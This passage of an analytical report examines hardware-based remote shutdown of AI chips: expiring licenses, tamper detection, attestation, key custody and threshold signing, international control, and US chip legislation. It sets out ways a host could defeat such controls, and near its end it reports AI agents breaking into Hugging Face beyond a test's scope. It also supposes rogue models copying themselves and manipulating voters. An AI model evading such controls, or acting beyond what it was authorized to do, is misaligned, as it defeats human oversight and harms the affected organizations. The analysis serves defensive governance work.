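Firefox add-ons didn't all fail at once, because each copy of the browser checks them about every 24 hours, at a time that differs from user to user. A licensed chip that checked its expiry date once a day would likewise add up to a day to the stopping delay. One of Mozilla's first steps was to send out an update that told browsers to skip the check, so that users whose add-ons still worked would keep them. Under pressure, Mozilla had switched a fail-closed system to fail-open. A licensing authority whose mistake had halted hospitals would feel the same pressure, and if it had a way to switch off the check on every chip, an attacker would want to use it too.

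Mozilla began to send out the proper repair, a replacement certificate, less than nine hours after staff learned of the problem, and it took another 6 to 12 hours to reach most users. Some of the delay came from good security. Mozilla keeps its most important signing key in an offline device, so an engineer had to drive to it. The first few attempts didn't produce the right certificate, and each took an hour or two to test. If a licensing authority had a similar fault and took as long to fix it, every chip on 12-hour licenses with no reserve would halt.

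Saint-Andre and Miller found that the teams whose systems made the signatures knew about the certificate's expiry date, but had reason to believe that Firefox ignored such dates. The teams that wrote the checking code knew that Firefox ignored the dates on some certificates, but may not have realized that it still checked this one. The testers didn't know they needed to cover this case. Saint-Andre and Miller blame no individual or team, and conclude that nobody understood the whole system well enough.

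A licensing scheme would be at least as complicated, with chip makers, regulators, couriers and data centers all making their own assumptions. Spreading out the renewal dates wouldn't protect it from this kind of mistake. Nearly all the add-ons depended on one shared certificate, and if the authority's signing system similarly relied on a certificate that somebody forgot to renew, it could stop issuing valid licenses to everyone at once.

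Telephone networks have had the same problem. In December 2018, customers of the British network O2 lost mobile data because a certificate had expired in software from the equipment maker Ericsson. The certificate was Ericsson's, so neither O2 nor its customers had let anything lapse.

### Clocks the host can't reset

While some of Mozilla's staff worked on the new certificate, others worked on a version of Firefox that would check certificates against a different date. This would have made every existing add-on work again without a new signature. A hostile host could use the same method on a licensed machine. If the license check relies on the computer's calendar clock, the host only has to change the date in the settings.

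The chip could request the time from a trusted server and require a signed reply. A nonce would prove that the server replied after the chip sent its request, but wouldn't show how long the host delayed the reply. The host could also block the request, and a chip that is off the network can't reach the server.

Signed dates give a chip a lower bound on the current date. Once it has accepted a license dated Tuesday, it can reject any earlier date. This stops the host from turning the clock back to before the last accepted license's date, but the host can still try to freeze the clock at that date.

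The chip needs its own timer to measure the time since it requested its current license, but it doesn't need to track the date. It can start the timer when it creates the nonce and halt 12 hours later unless it has received another license. If it started the timer on delivery instead, a host could obtain a license early and withhold it from the chip until the old one ran out. This would double the longest time the chip could keep running after a refusal, from 12 hours to 24.

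A timer normally stops when the power is cut. The chip should therefore lose its remaining permission whenever it loses power. Otherwise, a host could switch the chip off for a month and then resume with the same permission remaining. Petrie's security blocks already lose their permission when they lose power.

The host may be able to slow even a timer inside the chip. The timer runs off either an oscillator circuit on the chip, whose speed varies with voltage and temperature, or a crystal next to the chip, which the host could replace with a slower one. The firmware design compares several clocks to detect this, but that helps only if the clocks don't all run off the same oscillator.

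#### Counting work instead of hours

Designers can avoid some of these difficulties by making the license expire after a fixed number of calculations rather than a fixed length of time. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* lists both options. Counting calculations doesn't require a clock. It is also the natural choice for limiting the training of new models, because training a frontier model takes an enormous number of calculations however slowly the owner does it.

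A license that limits elapsed time is more reliable for shutdown than one that limits work, because an idle chip uses very little of a work allowance. If a rogue copy has an allowance worth 12 hours at full speed and runs for only ten minutes a day, it can continue for 72 days after the authority refuses it another, provided the host keeps the power on. Under a 12-hour time limit, it would halt within 12 hours however little it ran. The R and T in the formula are therefore reliable only if the license measures time, since the host can stretch both under a work limit by running the copy slowly.

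The authority would still have limited the total work to 12 hours' worth. That might prevent some kinds of harm, but a rogue model may need only a few minutes to send a copy of itself elsewhere.

The firmware design counts clock cycles. This falls between a time limit and a work limit, because cycles continue on an idle chip but take longer on a slowed one. The safest license would set both limits and halt the chip when it reached either.

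Either kind of limit needs a meter that the host can't alter, and today's chips don't clearly have one. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that Nvidia's H100 already tracks its calculations, data traffic and power use. But these counters are designed for finding faults, and firmware can access them, so Ansari considers them the weakest basis for metering against an adversary. He recommends them for the near term in domestic regulation, where cloud companies cooperate. He classes purpose-built metering as still needing research and development, and cites an assessment that found no working prototypes. Until such meters exist, a host who controls the firmware could set the counter back every 11 hours, and may not need to forge a license or block a message.

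## How tampering is detected, and what detection can trigger

A host who resets a chip's meter or removes its license check no longer needs a license. A shutdown scheme therefore has to make such tampering halt the chip, or at least alert the authority, before the host benefits.

Designers can use four kinds of protection. Tamper resistance makes interference difficult or expensive. Tamper evidence leaves traces that an inspector can find later, like the broken seal on a medicine bottle. Tamper response makes the device act by itself, for instance by erasing its keys or permanently disabling itself. With remote attestation, the device sends a signed report on the software it is running. The protections give an authority that is far away very different things:

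| Protection | If the chip is online | If the chip is disconnected |
|---|---|---|
| Resistance | More time before the host succeeds | The same |
| Evidence | Nothing until an inspector visits | Nothing until an inspector finds the chip |
| Response | The chip stops, and so do its reports | The chip stops, though the authority may not know why it is silent |
| Attestation | A regular report on the chip's software | No report |

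O'Gara and colleagues use "tamper-proof" only for protection that no relevant attacker has the skill or money to defeat. They add that existing protections have had little testing on the powerful chips used for AI.

### Sealing a chip that runs hot

Companies have sold sealed, tamper-responsive devices for storing cryptographic keys for decades. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, count four on the market with the highest rating under the US government's standard. Nobody has publicly broken any of the four, although researchers did break an older device from one of the makers, IBM. Petrie and Aarne still think states can probably defeat the best enclosures available today, though they find the cost per device hard to estimate. This probable weakness is a problem for the FlexHEG proposal, because Petrie and colleagues say its enclosures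 must resist even highly motivated states.

AI chips are also harder to seal than a small key-storage device. One recent Nvidia chip gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, about as much as a small electric heater. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) points out that the cooling and the fast connections between chips have to pass through the enclosure.

A larger enclosure around a whole server or rack leaves more room for cooling and is quicker to design. But chips fail, and nobody can open the enclosure to replace them without defeating its purpose. Suppose each chip has a 5 percent chance of failing in a year (an invented figure). A sealed rack of 72 chips then has only a 2.5 percent chance of lasting a year without a failure, and after four years about 13 of its chips will have failed. The maker could include spares. Another drawback is that an attacker who opened the rack would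 get all 72 chips at once.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* doubts that the security features of current and next-generation AI chips will be robust. Individual researchers with small budgets have repeatedly defeated such features in other leading companies' products, and manufacturers have commercial reasons to put speed first. The iPhone offers some evidence that companies can improve. Breaking its protections was common in the early 2010s, but publicly known methods now work only on phones whose software is several years out of date. AI chips would have to improve before they leave the factory, because a hardware flaw usually can't be fixed afterwards, and replacing four million Nvidia H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

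### What a chip can do when it detects an intrusion

A tamper-responsive enclosure has sensors, such as a fine conductive mesh whose electrical properties change if somebody damages it. When the sensors detect a breach, the device can erase its secret keys, blow many tiny fuses or destroy its circuits.

Erasing the keys protects secret data and prevents the chip from signing further reports. It doesn't stop the chip from computing, so a host who only wants to run a stolen model might not mind. Remote shutdown requires Petrie and Aarne's stronger option, in which the device permanently disables the chip before an attacker can remove the check.

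The sensors need power even when the chip is switched off, and O'Gara and colleagues suggest keeping them powered during shipping too. A backup battery would help, but the designer has to decide whether the device should treat a flat battery as tampering. If it does, chips that spend too long in a warehouse will destroy themselves; otherwise, an attacker can wait for the battery to run down and then tamper with the chip undetected.

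One way around this, which needs no battery, is to derive the chip's secret key from small physical irregularities in the enclosure. Any breach changes the irregularities, so the chip can no longer reconstruct the key. However, reconstructing the key may take seconds, so Petrie and Aarne would add sensors that react in closer to milliseconds. Losing the key disables the chip only if the chip needs it for something essential, such as decrypting its firmware. A single employee of the manufacturer could undo this protection for every chip of the same design by leaking an unencrypted copy of that firmware.

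If detection permanently disables a chip, false alarms would also destroy working hardware. In a cluster of 16,000 chips, a rate of one false alarm per chip every thousand years would mean 16 a year. At $30,000 per chip, the annual loss would be $480,000, which a large company could afford. At one false alarm per chip every ten years, it would be $48 million. Owners would press for less sensitive sensors, which would also help an attacker. A saboteur could trigger the response on purpose, but anyone with that much access to a chip could also smash it.

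### How a chip reports on itself

An authority that can't visit a chip can ask it for a report. The exchange resembles the one that releases a model's decryption key to an enclave, but the signature on the report depends on work the manufacturer did years earlier:

1. At the factory, chip 12 receives its own private key, stored where its owner can't read it. The manufacturer records the matching public key.
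2. When the chip starts, it measures each program before running it and combines the results into a single running value.
3. When the authority asks for a report, the chip signs the running value together with the authority's nonce.
4. The authority uses the manufacturer's records to find chip 12's public key and to confirm that the manufacturer hasn't withdrawn it. It can then check the report and compare the running value with a reference value for approved software.

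To illustrate the second step with toy numbers, suppose the chip loads three programs whose hashes are 4, 9 and 2. The running value starts at 0. For each program, the chip multiplies the value by 10, adds the hash, divides by 97 and keeps the remainder. This gives 4, then 49, then 7, because 492 = 5 × 97 + 7. If the host alters the second program so that its hash is 8, the chip gets 4, 48 and 94. The authority expects 7, so it knows something has changed. A real chip uses a cryptographic hash for this, which makes it impractical to find a different set of programs with the same final value.

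The report can be trusted only if the private key stays secret. A host who extracted the key could use it to sign any report, and the authority would keep receiving reassuring reports about a chip it no longer controlled. This is worse than receiving no reports, which would at least give the authority a reason to investigate.

The check depends just as much on the manufacturer's records. If someone adds a false public key to them, a device that isn't a genuine chip can pass. If the reference value is wrong, the authority will approve altered software. For a government that has to check chips from a manufacturer it doesn't trust, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that the two sides could produce the reference value together by simulating an approved start-up on protected hardware. They would still need to trust the first program in the chain, since no earlier program measures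 it. They might have to use a microscope to examine the memory that stores it.

Attestation also describes only the software, not the chip's physical condition. If a host alters a circuit but leaves the programs alone, the running value in the report stays the same. A report is evidence against physical tampering only if the chip is built to erase its signing key when its sensors detect a breach. A valid signature then shows that the sensors had detected nothing by the time the chip signed.

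An ordinary report also does not show who has the machine. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, Intel has published a way for an operator to sign a statement that it controls a particular machine, but the tools for using it were not yet available when the post appeared. Such a statement would help an authority recognize machines in a trusted company's data center. A hostile operator could sign one too, but the authority would have no reason to accept it.

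### What a missing report means

Petrie and Aarne suggest that each chip could frequently send an "all OK" signal, and that somebody should investigate any chip that misses one. But chips can miss a signal for many reasons. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 chips, training stopped 466 times in 54 days, or eight to nine times a day. Meta traced 78 percent of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed hardware problems. These interruptions aren't the same as missed signals, but they show how often large clusters break down without any tampering.

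Suppose an authority oversees 100,000 chips, and faults cause 100 of them to miss a report on an ordinary day. If five more miss a report because an owner tampered with them, the authority sees 105 missing reports, fewer than 5 percent of which are due to tampering. During a network outage, it might see 20,000 missing reports, including the same five.

The authority could refuse a new license to any chip that hasn't reported. This would do little harm to the owner of a faulty chip, which isn't working anyway, but it wouldn't stop a chip whose license check is already gone. For example, a host could disconnect a chip at noon, just after a report, and remove the check by evening. If the next report is due at midnight, the authority would notice it was missing only after the chip could run without a license.

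A disconnected chip has to detect the intrusion and disable itself without help. If it doesn't, even an authority that correctly guesses what has happened can only send people to look for the chip.

### Who is trying to break the chip

How much protection a chip needs depends on the attacker. O'Gara and colleagues distinguish attackers who spend little and fear discovery, attackers who spend heavily but still want to stay hidden, and attackers who spend heavily and don't care who knows. Tamper evidence can deter the first two, but it won't deter a government that has openly abandoned an agreement. Against that government, the chip itself has to prevent tampering.

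Petrie's 2025 off-switch is mainly meant to defeat a covert billion-dollar project, but he also considers a state that possesses the chips and openly tries to unlock them. Such a state might have helped design or manufacture the chips, and it might know of unpublished weaknesses in the cryptography. The attacks he considers include exploiting design flaws, causing errors during a check, altering circuits, extracting secrets, compromising the supply chain and breaking the cryptography.

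His main defense is redundancy, with thousands of separate license checks spread across each chip. An attacker who has to physically alter the circuits must repeat the work on every chip, and each alteration might ruin the chip. If unlocking a chip takes 10,000 alterations, and each has a 99.9 percent chance of leaving the chip working, the chip survives them all with a probability of 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. At that rate, $1 billion would not be enough to produce 10,000 unlocked chips.

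These numbers are invented, and the result is very sensitive to them. If the attacker's success rate rises to 99.99 percent per alteration, about 37 percent of chips survive, and the attacker needs about 27,000 chips to end up with 10,000 unlocked ones.

Redundancy raises the cost of a large operation much more than that of a small one. An attacker with $1 billion can spend $100,000 per chip on 10,000 chips, or $125 million per chip on the eight chips of one server. At $125 million per chip, the attacker can afford to work slowly and ruin many chips.

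Since Petrie's design is untested, there is no measured cost to compare with either attacker's budget.

### What happened to enclaves in 2025

In 2025, academic teams with physical access to servers defeated the protections of widely used secure enclaves from Intel and AMD. SecurityWeek reported that one team's work also broke the attestation of Nvidia's AI chips.

The manufacturers didn't regard this as a failure of their products. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), named after the latest finding, says the research doesn't change the company's position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the same about AMD's enclaves and adds that the company plans no mitigations.

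In a later notice about a different case, *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, AMD still places an attack that requires physical access outside the threats its enclaves are meant to withstand, but it recommends updates as an additional layer of defense. The updates, released for some of its processors on December 2, 2025, don't fix the problem in the earlier notice.

The manufacturers' position is reasonable for their usual customers. A bank that rents an enclave from a large cloud company can rely on guards, locked doors and cameras to keep strangers away from the machine. But remote shutdown has to work when the attacker is the host, who controls the building and the guards. An authority that used today's enclaves for this would be relying on protection that their makers expressly decline to promise.

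### Inspecting a sample of chips

If chips can't reliably report tampering, inspectors can look for it. They don't have to examine every chip. Suppose an owner has altered 1 percent of a large stock. A randomly chosen chip is unaltered with a probability of 0.99, so the chance of finding at least one altered chip in a sample of n is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

If 1 percent of an owner's chips have been altered, a random sample of 100 has a 63 percent chance of including at least one altered chip, and a sample of 300 has a 95 percent chance. The total number of chips hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample. Inspecting 300 chips would therefore probably catch an owner who had altered 10,000, the number Petrie wants to prevent, out of a million.

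The calculation assumes that inspectors can choose at random from all the chips. Petrie and Aarne raise the possibility that an owner might report the altered ones as "lost". The inspectors would then find nothing wrong with the rest. They could count every missing chip as altered, but some chips really do get lost. Chips the authority doesn't know about can't be sampled.

It also assumes that inspectors recognize every altered chip they examine. If they miss half, 300 inspections have a 78 percent chance of finding one, and raising that to 95 percent takes about 600. Checking a seal is quick, but finding a small change inside a chip may require taking the chip apart layer by layer. Petrie proposes doing this to a sample of newly made chips to detect tampering during manufacturing. Destroying 300 chips at $30,000 each would cost $9 million, excluding laboratory costs.

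Sampling works badly against a small operation. If the owner of a million chips has altered only eight, 300 inspections have about a 0.24 percent chance of finding one of them. Raising that chance to 95 percent would take about 312,000 inspections. Inspections can therefore deter an owner from secretly unlocking a large cluster, but they give almost no protection against a single server that runs a rogue model.

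Inspections are also slow. In the formula for the stopping delay, waiting for an inspector to find an alteration adds to D, the time the authority takes to detect the problem and decide. With a visit every three months, D could be three months even if the inspector is certain to find the altered chip.

### What treaty proposals add

Proposals for verifying international agreements try to make each of these assumptions more realistic. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* would have inspectors follow random samples of chips from the factory to their destruction, checking where they are and who owns them. Owners would have to explain any lost chips. Data centers' existing security cameras could record who opens a machine between visits, and inspectors could check the cameras for tampering. The host country's representatives would accompany the inspectors to prevent spying, as they do in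 nuclear arms control.

The proposals also rely on people to report tampering that technical checks miss. Altering thousands of chips takes staff, and any of them might talk to an inspector or a foreign intelligence service. A person with experience in chip manufacturing told the researchers that changing an existing design normally requires several layers of approval and leaves a paper trail. Petrie and Aarne cite Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests, which involved dozens of employees, as one of the larger known deceptions by a company. They think a state could involve hundreds of specialists in a covert operation. Insiders are less likely to expose a thief tampering with one server, because that takes very few people.

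Petrie and Aarne argue that imperfect verification can still be useful because it makes cheating more costly and risky. This is plausible, but their example, the Biological Weapons Convention, is awkward. The convention has no routine inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret biological weapons program for years after joining.

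## Who holds the signing keys and can refuse permission

Tamper protection enforces a chip's license check, but the check accepts any license with a valid signature. Whoever holds the signing key therefore controls even a perfectly protected chip. Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026), in *Resourced Authority*, conclude that the key holder is the real governing authority. A contractor's engineer who has the key controls the chips even if a statute names a regulator as the authority.

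### Stolen and lost keys

Someone who steals the key can sign as many licenses as they like, and the authority may not notice, because it still has its own copy and a host with forged licenses doesn't need to contact it. The authority would see only that renewal requests from some chips had stopped, which also happens when chips break or their owners retire them.

Recovering from the theft of a signing key would be hard with Petrie's security blocks, because the factory builds the authority's public key into the circuits. This prevents a host from substituting its own key, but also prevents the authority from switching to a new key after a theft. The authority would have to recall the chips or accept that the thief can unlock them.

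Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches of chips. If a million chips came in 100 batches, one stolen key would unlock 10,000 of them, the number he wants to protect. Smaller batches would limit the damage further, but only if the authority stores the keys separately, because a thief who breaks into a vault that holds all of them can unlock every batch.

The opposite danger is that a fire or a saboteur destroys every copy of the key. Nobody could then sign new licenses, and the chips would stop permanently as their current licenses expired. For a million chips at $30,000 each, the loss would be $30 billion.

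Petrie's remedy is to keep encrypted backups in several places, inside sealed devices that can sign messages without revealing the key. But each extra backup increases the risk of theft. Suppose each copy independently has a hypothetical 5 percent chance of being stolen and 10 percent chance of being destroyed. With three copies instead of one, the chance that all are destroyed falls from 10 percent to 0.1 percent, but the chance that at least one is stolen rises from 5 percent to about 14 percent.

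### Holders who abuse the key or fail to act

Even if a signing key is secure against theft, the people who hold it can be pressured into misusing it. A government could order the authority to refuse licenses to an opposition newspaper's data center, or a criminal could blackmail an employee into signing licenses for a stolen model.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the FlexHEG paper on agreements between states, acknowledges that licenses for individual devices give a government substantially more power over their users. It also describes a milder mechanism, in which a chip locks unless it is close enough to an approved server. Whoever runs the server decides where chips may work but can't single out one owner's chips, so they also couldn't stop one rogue instance without stopping every chip in the area.

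The authority may also fail to refuse a license when it should. With a million chips to license, nobody can review each renewal by hand, so computers have to approve them automatically. They will keep approving a machine running a rogue model until somebody decides to remove it from the list of permitted chips. Officials might hesitate to remove it because the evidence is uncertain, because a bank uses the same machine, or because the model belongs to their own government.

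Automatic approval also lets attackers get licenses without stealing the key. If they can add chips to the list, the authority's computers will sign licenses for those chips.

### The chip maker's key

In Petrie's firmware design, the regulator signs the licenses, but the manufacturer signs the firmware that checks them. Whoever holds the manufacturer's key can sign a version that skips the check or accepts licenses from someone else, and a hostile host would install either. The regulator could therefore lose control if someone stole the manufacturer's key, even if its own key stayed secure. A court or government with power over the manufacturer could also order it to sign such a version.

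The firmware key can cause the opposite failure too. A version that rejects all licenses would halt every chip whose owner installed it.

The security blocks avoid this problem because they are circuits, which a firmware update can't rewrite. Building in the public key provides this protection, but it also makes a stolen signing key difficult to replace. The manufacturer could still hide a second key in the circuits when it designs the chip, so Petrie recommends auditing the final design.

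A FlexHEG device needs updates because its rules are supposed to change as AI develops. Petrie and Aarne propose that several parties approve each update, so that no single party can impose excessive restrictions. An update could also change how the device approves later updates, so one bad update could give one party permanent control.

### Splitting the power to sign

Threshold signing divides the power to sign among several holders. In an "m of n" scheme, any m of the n holders can issue a license together. The scheme can either give each holder a separate key and have the chip count the valid signatures, or split a single private key into shares.

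The toy key from the beginning shows how splitting works. Its private key was 7, and it turned the hash 4 into the signature 16. Let one holder have the share 3 and another the share 4, which add up to 7. Each raises the hash to the power of its share, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder:

4³ = 64 = 1 × 33 + 31, so the first holder sends 31.

4⁴ = 256 = 7 × 33 + 25, so the second holder sends 25.

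Multiplying the results gives the signature:

31 × 25 = 775 = 23 × 33 + 16, which gives 16.

The chip checks this signature as before. Neither holder revealed its share, so a thief who broke into one office would not find the whole key.

This version needs both holders. To let any three of five holders sign instead, the designer can hide the private key in a curve. For example, the formula 7 + 2x + x² equals 7, the key, when x is 0. Each of the five holders gets one share of the key, which is the formula's value at x = 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. The shares are 10, 15, 22, 31 and 42. Any three shares determine the curve, and therefore the key. The first three holders can calculate it as 3 × 10 − 3 × 15 + 22 = 7. Two holders can't identify the right curve, because many curves of this kind pass through their two points. Real systems do the arithmetic with remainders after division by a fixed number, so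 that two shares reveal nothing about the key, and they let three holders sign without ever reconstructing the key.

#### How much a 3-of-5 scheme helps

Suppose a thief has a 5 percent chance of stealing each of the five keys, independently of the others. Forged licenses become possible if the thief gets at least three. There are 10 ways to choose three keys out of five and 5 ways to choose four, so the probability is

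10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012, or about 0.12 percent.

Now suppose each holder has a 10 percent chance of being unavailable, again independently. Licensing fails if at least three are missing, because the remaining two can't sign:

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086, or about 0.86 percent.

The table compares this with other arrangements, using the same invented figures.

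| Signatures needed | Chance that forgery becomes possible | Chance that licensing fails | Who must refuse to stop a machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, from a single holder | 5% | 10% | That holder |
| Any 1 of 5 | 22.6% | 0.001% | All five |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.86% | Any three |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 41% | Any one |

A 3-of-5 scheme is much better than a single holder at preventing both forgery and failure. But the calculation assumes that the holders fail independently. If all five use the same model of key-storage device, and there is a 1 percent chance that a flaw in it exposes every key, the chance of forgery rises from 0.12 percent to about 1.1 percent. Five agencies of one government aren't independent either if the same president can dismiss all their heads.

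The last column matters most for shutdown. Under 5 of 5, one alert holder can stop a rogue machine, but one careless, bribed or hostile holder can also halt every machine in the scheme. If any one signature is enough, a single holder can keep a rogue machine running even if the other four refuse. Under 3 of 5, stopping the machine takes three refusals. If a thief has two of the keys, all three remaining holders must refuse, since any one of them could supply the third signature.

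Splitting the key also affects how quickly a machine stops. Suppose the five holders decide to refuse a rogue machine after 1, 3, 8, 30 and 50 hours. If renewal requires all five signatures, renewals end after 1 hour. If it requires any three, they end after 8 hours, and if it requires only one, they end after 50. The machine then keeps running until its remaining permission runs out.

For a scheme within one country, requiring signatures from 3 of 5 key holders seems a sensible compromise, provided the holders are independent and have agreed in advance on what would justify a refusal.

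### Sharing control between governments

States are less likely than agencies to trust one another with the power to halt their chips. Petrie and colleagues give several options for an international license. A chip could accept a license from any one of a set of governments, or require signatures from a majority or all of them.

*International Security Applications* favors requiring only one state's signature on a license, as a protection against abuse, because all the states would have to agree before they could disable anyone's chips. This would reassure a country that feared its rivals would shut down its economy. But it is the weakest arrangement for stopping a rogue model. If the model runs in a state's military data center and that state's government doesn't believe the model has gone rogue, it can keep the model running by signing the licenses itself.

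A government could also secretly run chips that it claims to have lost. The paper suggests that states could restore trust by refusing to license missing chips and proving that they had refused. This is difficult to prove because no evidence as simple as a signed license can show that a license was never issued. Petrie and Aarne think the proof would probably require hardware-backed evidence from every device that contains the private key.

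If all the states must sign, any one of them can stop a rogue instance, but it can also threaten to halt everyone's chips unless the others make concessions. The FlexHEG paper describes an especially dangerous case, in which a state has secretly found a way around the controls on its own chips. That state could refuse to sign and disable its rivals' chips while its own kept working.

#### Unanimous rules with majority extensions

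The paper's basic proposal for firmware updates tries to prevent this kind of blackmail. All the approving states must sign any new set of rules, which lasts for a limited time, such as three months. If they can't agree on a replacement, a majority can extend the current rules. No state can then change the rules or freeze the system by itself.

This works well for keeping chips running, but less well in an emergency. If a new model turns out to be dangerous, every state has to agree before the rules can forbid it, so the state least worried about the risk decides. Meanwhile, a majority can keep extending the old rules, which allow the model. And with only three approving states, two could still refuse an extension until the third gives in to their demands.

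Extensions create another loophole if one state can sign them alone. That state could publicly agree to stricter rules and secretly extend the old ones for its own data centers. The chips there could not detect that newer rules existed. The paper suggests keeping each state's key in a device that numbers everything it signs and will not sign conflicting updates, but leaves the details to further research.

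Under a voting system, powerful states would probably insist on enough votes to block new rules, as the paper predicts. If new rules need 67 votes out of 100, for example, a state needs 34 to block them. Blocking a new rule leaves the chips running, but blocking a license halts them. A government might therefore demand a veto over new rules but refuse to let anyone else veto its licenses.

#### Letting affected people decide

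Chandra and colleagues would give the people affected by an AI agent a say in whether it keeps its license. In each period, these people contribute units of a special currency for or against the agent. To stop wealthy participants from dominating, the scheme takes the square root of each contribution, adds up the roots on each side and squares each total. Five supporters who give 4 units each produce (5 × 2)² = 100, while one opponent who gives 36 produces 6² = 36. The agent keeps its license even though its supporters contributed only 20 units in total.

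After the vote, someone still has to sign the license that unlocks the chips. Chandra and colleagues suggest a regulator, an escrow agent (a neutral party that keeps the key for the others) or a group of representatives who sign jointly. A dishonest key holder could ignore the result of the vote.

The scheme is also unsuitable for the most dangerous rogue models, as its designers recognize. They exclude catastrophic and irreversible harm from its scope, and say a separate safety limit must override the vote in those cases. They also want a halt to be a pause followed by a review, not an instant kill switch. They see the main unsolved problem as the risk that the agent might manipulate the people who vote on it, which a capable rogue model would have a strong incentive to do.

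### The dispute over Nvidia's chips

Governments and companies already disagree about who could switch off AI chips. In July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip it was selling in China. They mentioned American lawmakers' calls for tracking and, Fortune (2025) reported, cited unnamed American experts as saying that Nvidia had mature technology to track, locate and remotely disable its chips. A claim by unnamed experts is weak evidence that the H20 contained an off-switch, but the summons shows how a foreign government may react to the possibility of one.

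In August, Nvidia responded, "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware," according to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports chip tracking. Nvidia argued that a built-in switch would give hackers and hostile governments a single point to attack. The company had a commercial reason to say this because it wanted to keep selling in China, but the argument is sound for any scheme that relies on one key. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law also objects that compulsory security mechanisms could create new weaknesses in chips.

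The Clipper chip, which the US government proposed in 1993, gives the critics some support. It would encrypt telephone calls but let officials listen in with a warrant, and two agencies would each hold half of every chip's key. The next year, the researcher Matt Blaze found a way to use the encryption while making the agencies' keys useless. Splitting the keys didn't prevent this, because the weakness was in how the chip identified itself. The flaw let users escape government control but gave outsiders no power over other people's chips, so it is better evidence that such controls can be unreliable than that hackers will take them over.

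The harder objection is that a government could misuse the keys for political ends. The June 2026 directive on Anthropic's models showed that the US government could cut off foreign users within days, and a license key would give it similar power over chips abroad.

#### What supporters answer

Threshold signing addresses much of the concern about a single target, because an attacker would have to steal several keys or find a flaw in the chips.

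Petrie and colleagues also want the FlexHEG design to be open source, so that anyone can search it for hidden switches. Experts from rival states would review the design decisions together and take sample components apart to see whether they match the documents. This is a good answer to the fear of a secret off-switch, but it does much less about an openly declared one, because a Chinese buyer could verify every circuit and still depend on an American signature.

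Giving China a share of the keys would address that fear but also give it a say in shutdown. If any one signature were enough to keep chips running, China could keep a rogue model running. If every keyholder had to sign, China could halt American chips by refusing. No technical design removes this choice, so the states would have to decide whether they are more worried about a rogue model or about each other.

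*International Security Applications* adds some limits on abuse. Governments would use enforcement only on specialized AI chips, never on people's phones or computers, and could write protections into their laws or constitutions. The paper also considers a ratchet, under which rules could only become more permissive. Owners wouldn't have to fear that a later update would add a kill switch, but the authority also couldn't add restrictions after discovering a new danger.

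Supporters can also offer owners an appeal, as the American shutdown bill does. With expiring licenses, the chips will usually halt before the appeal ends. A hospital that was wrongly refused a license would therefore need a fast decision or a temporary license, but a rogue model's host would ask for a temporary license too.

### The Chip Security Act

The US Chip Security Act is mainly about smuggling. Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster introduced it in May 2025, and a House committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. On December 3, Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval congressional leaders needed to include it in the annual defense bill, according to people familiar with the talks cited in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress still has to pass the defense bill, which it has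 done every year for more than half a century.

In June, Huizenga (2026) proposed a version for the House defense bill, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*. It would give the Commerce Secretary a year to require that exported AI chips have a mechanism for checking whether someone has illegally diverted them. The mechanism could be a signal that reveals a chip's approximate location, but regular audits could also count.

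The June text neither requires nor forbids remote disabling. It says that nothing in the section directs the Secretary to require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The Center for AI Safety Action Fund describes the Act as forbidding kill switches, but a law that doesn't direct an official to do something may still allow it, and the text leaves the Secretary's other powers intact. The text also lets the Secretary require improved mechanisms after studying ways to prevent unauthorized use. A future Secretary might try to include an off-switch among them, and chip companies would cite the kill-switch clause in court.

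Two other provisions make the Act a poor basis for stopping rogue models. It doesn't apply to chips in the United States, where many of the most capable models run. It also doesn't direct the Secretary to require a location check that involves physical changes to the hardware. Eastland's sources say negotiators made minimal changes to the bill before including it in the final defense package.

Nvidia has become more willing to track its chips. Foster says its representatives told him privately, but never in writing, that they could comply with the Act (Infobae, *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus*, 2026). In November the company said it would require certain cloud providers outside the United States to use its tracking technology (The Standard, *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*). Neither step would let anyone switch off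 a chip remotely.

Foster originally planned to go further than the bill does. He told Reuters before introducing it that he wanted regulators to prevent chips without a proper export license from starting up. Infobae reports that he now intends to propose a stricter bill next year, which would require each advanced chip to verify an operating license before going online. If that license is cryptographic, Congress will have to decide who holds the key.

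## Copies the authority does not know about or cannot reach

A rogue copy can keep running even if the authority's keys are perfectly secure. The authority can't refuse a license to a copy it hasn't found, and refusing one has no effect if the copy runs on a chip that works without licenses.

### How long recent incidents took to find

Hugging Face detected the July attack on its systems before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents in an internal cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face's systems on July 11 and extended their access over the next two days. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself and announced it on July 16. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer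 asking whether the attack had affected its data. On July 19, a security alert led OpenAI to investigate activity on its own network, and on July 20 it connected that activity to the attack. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) adds that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked for some credentials to be revoked and found that they already had been.

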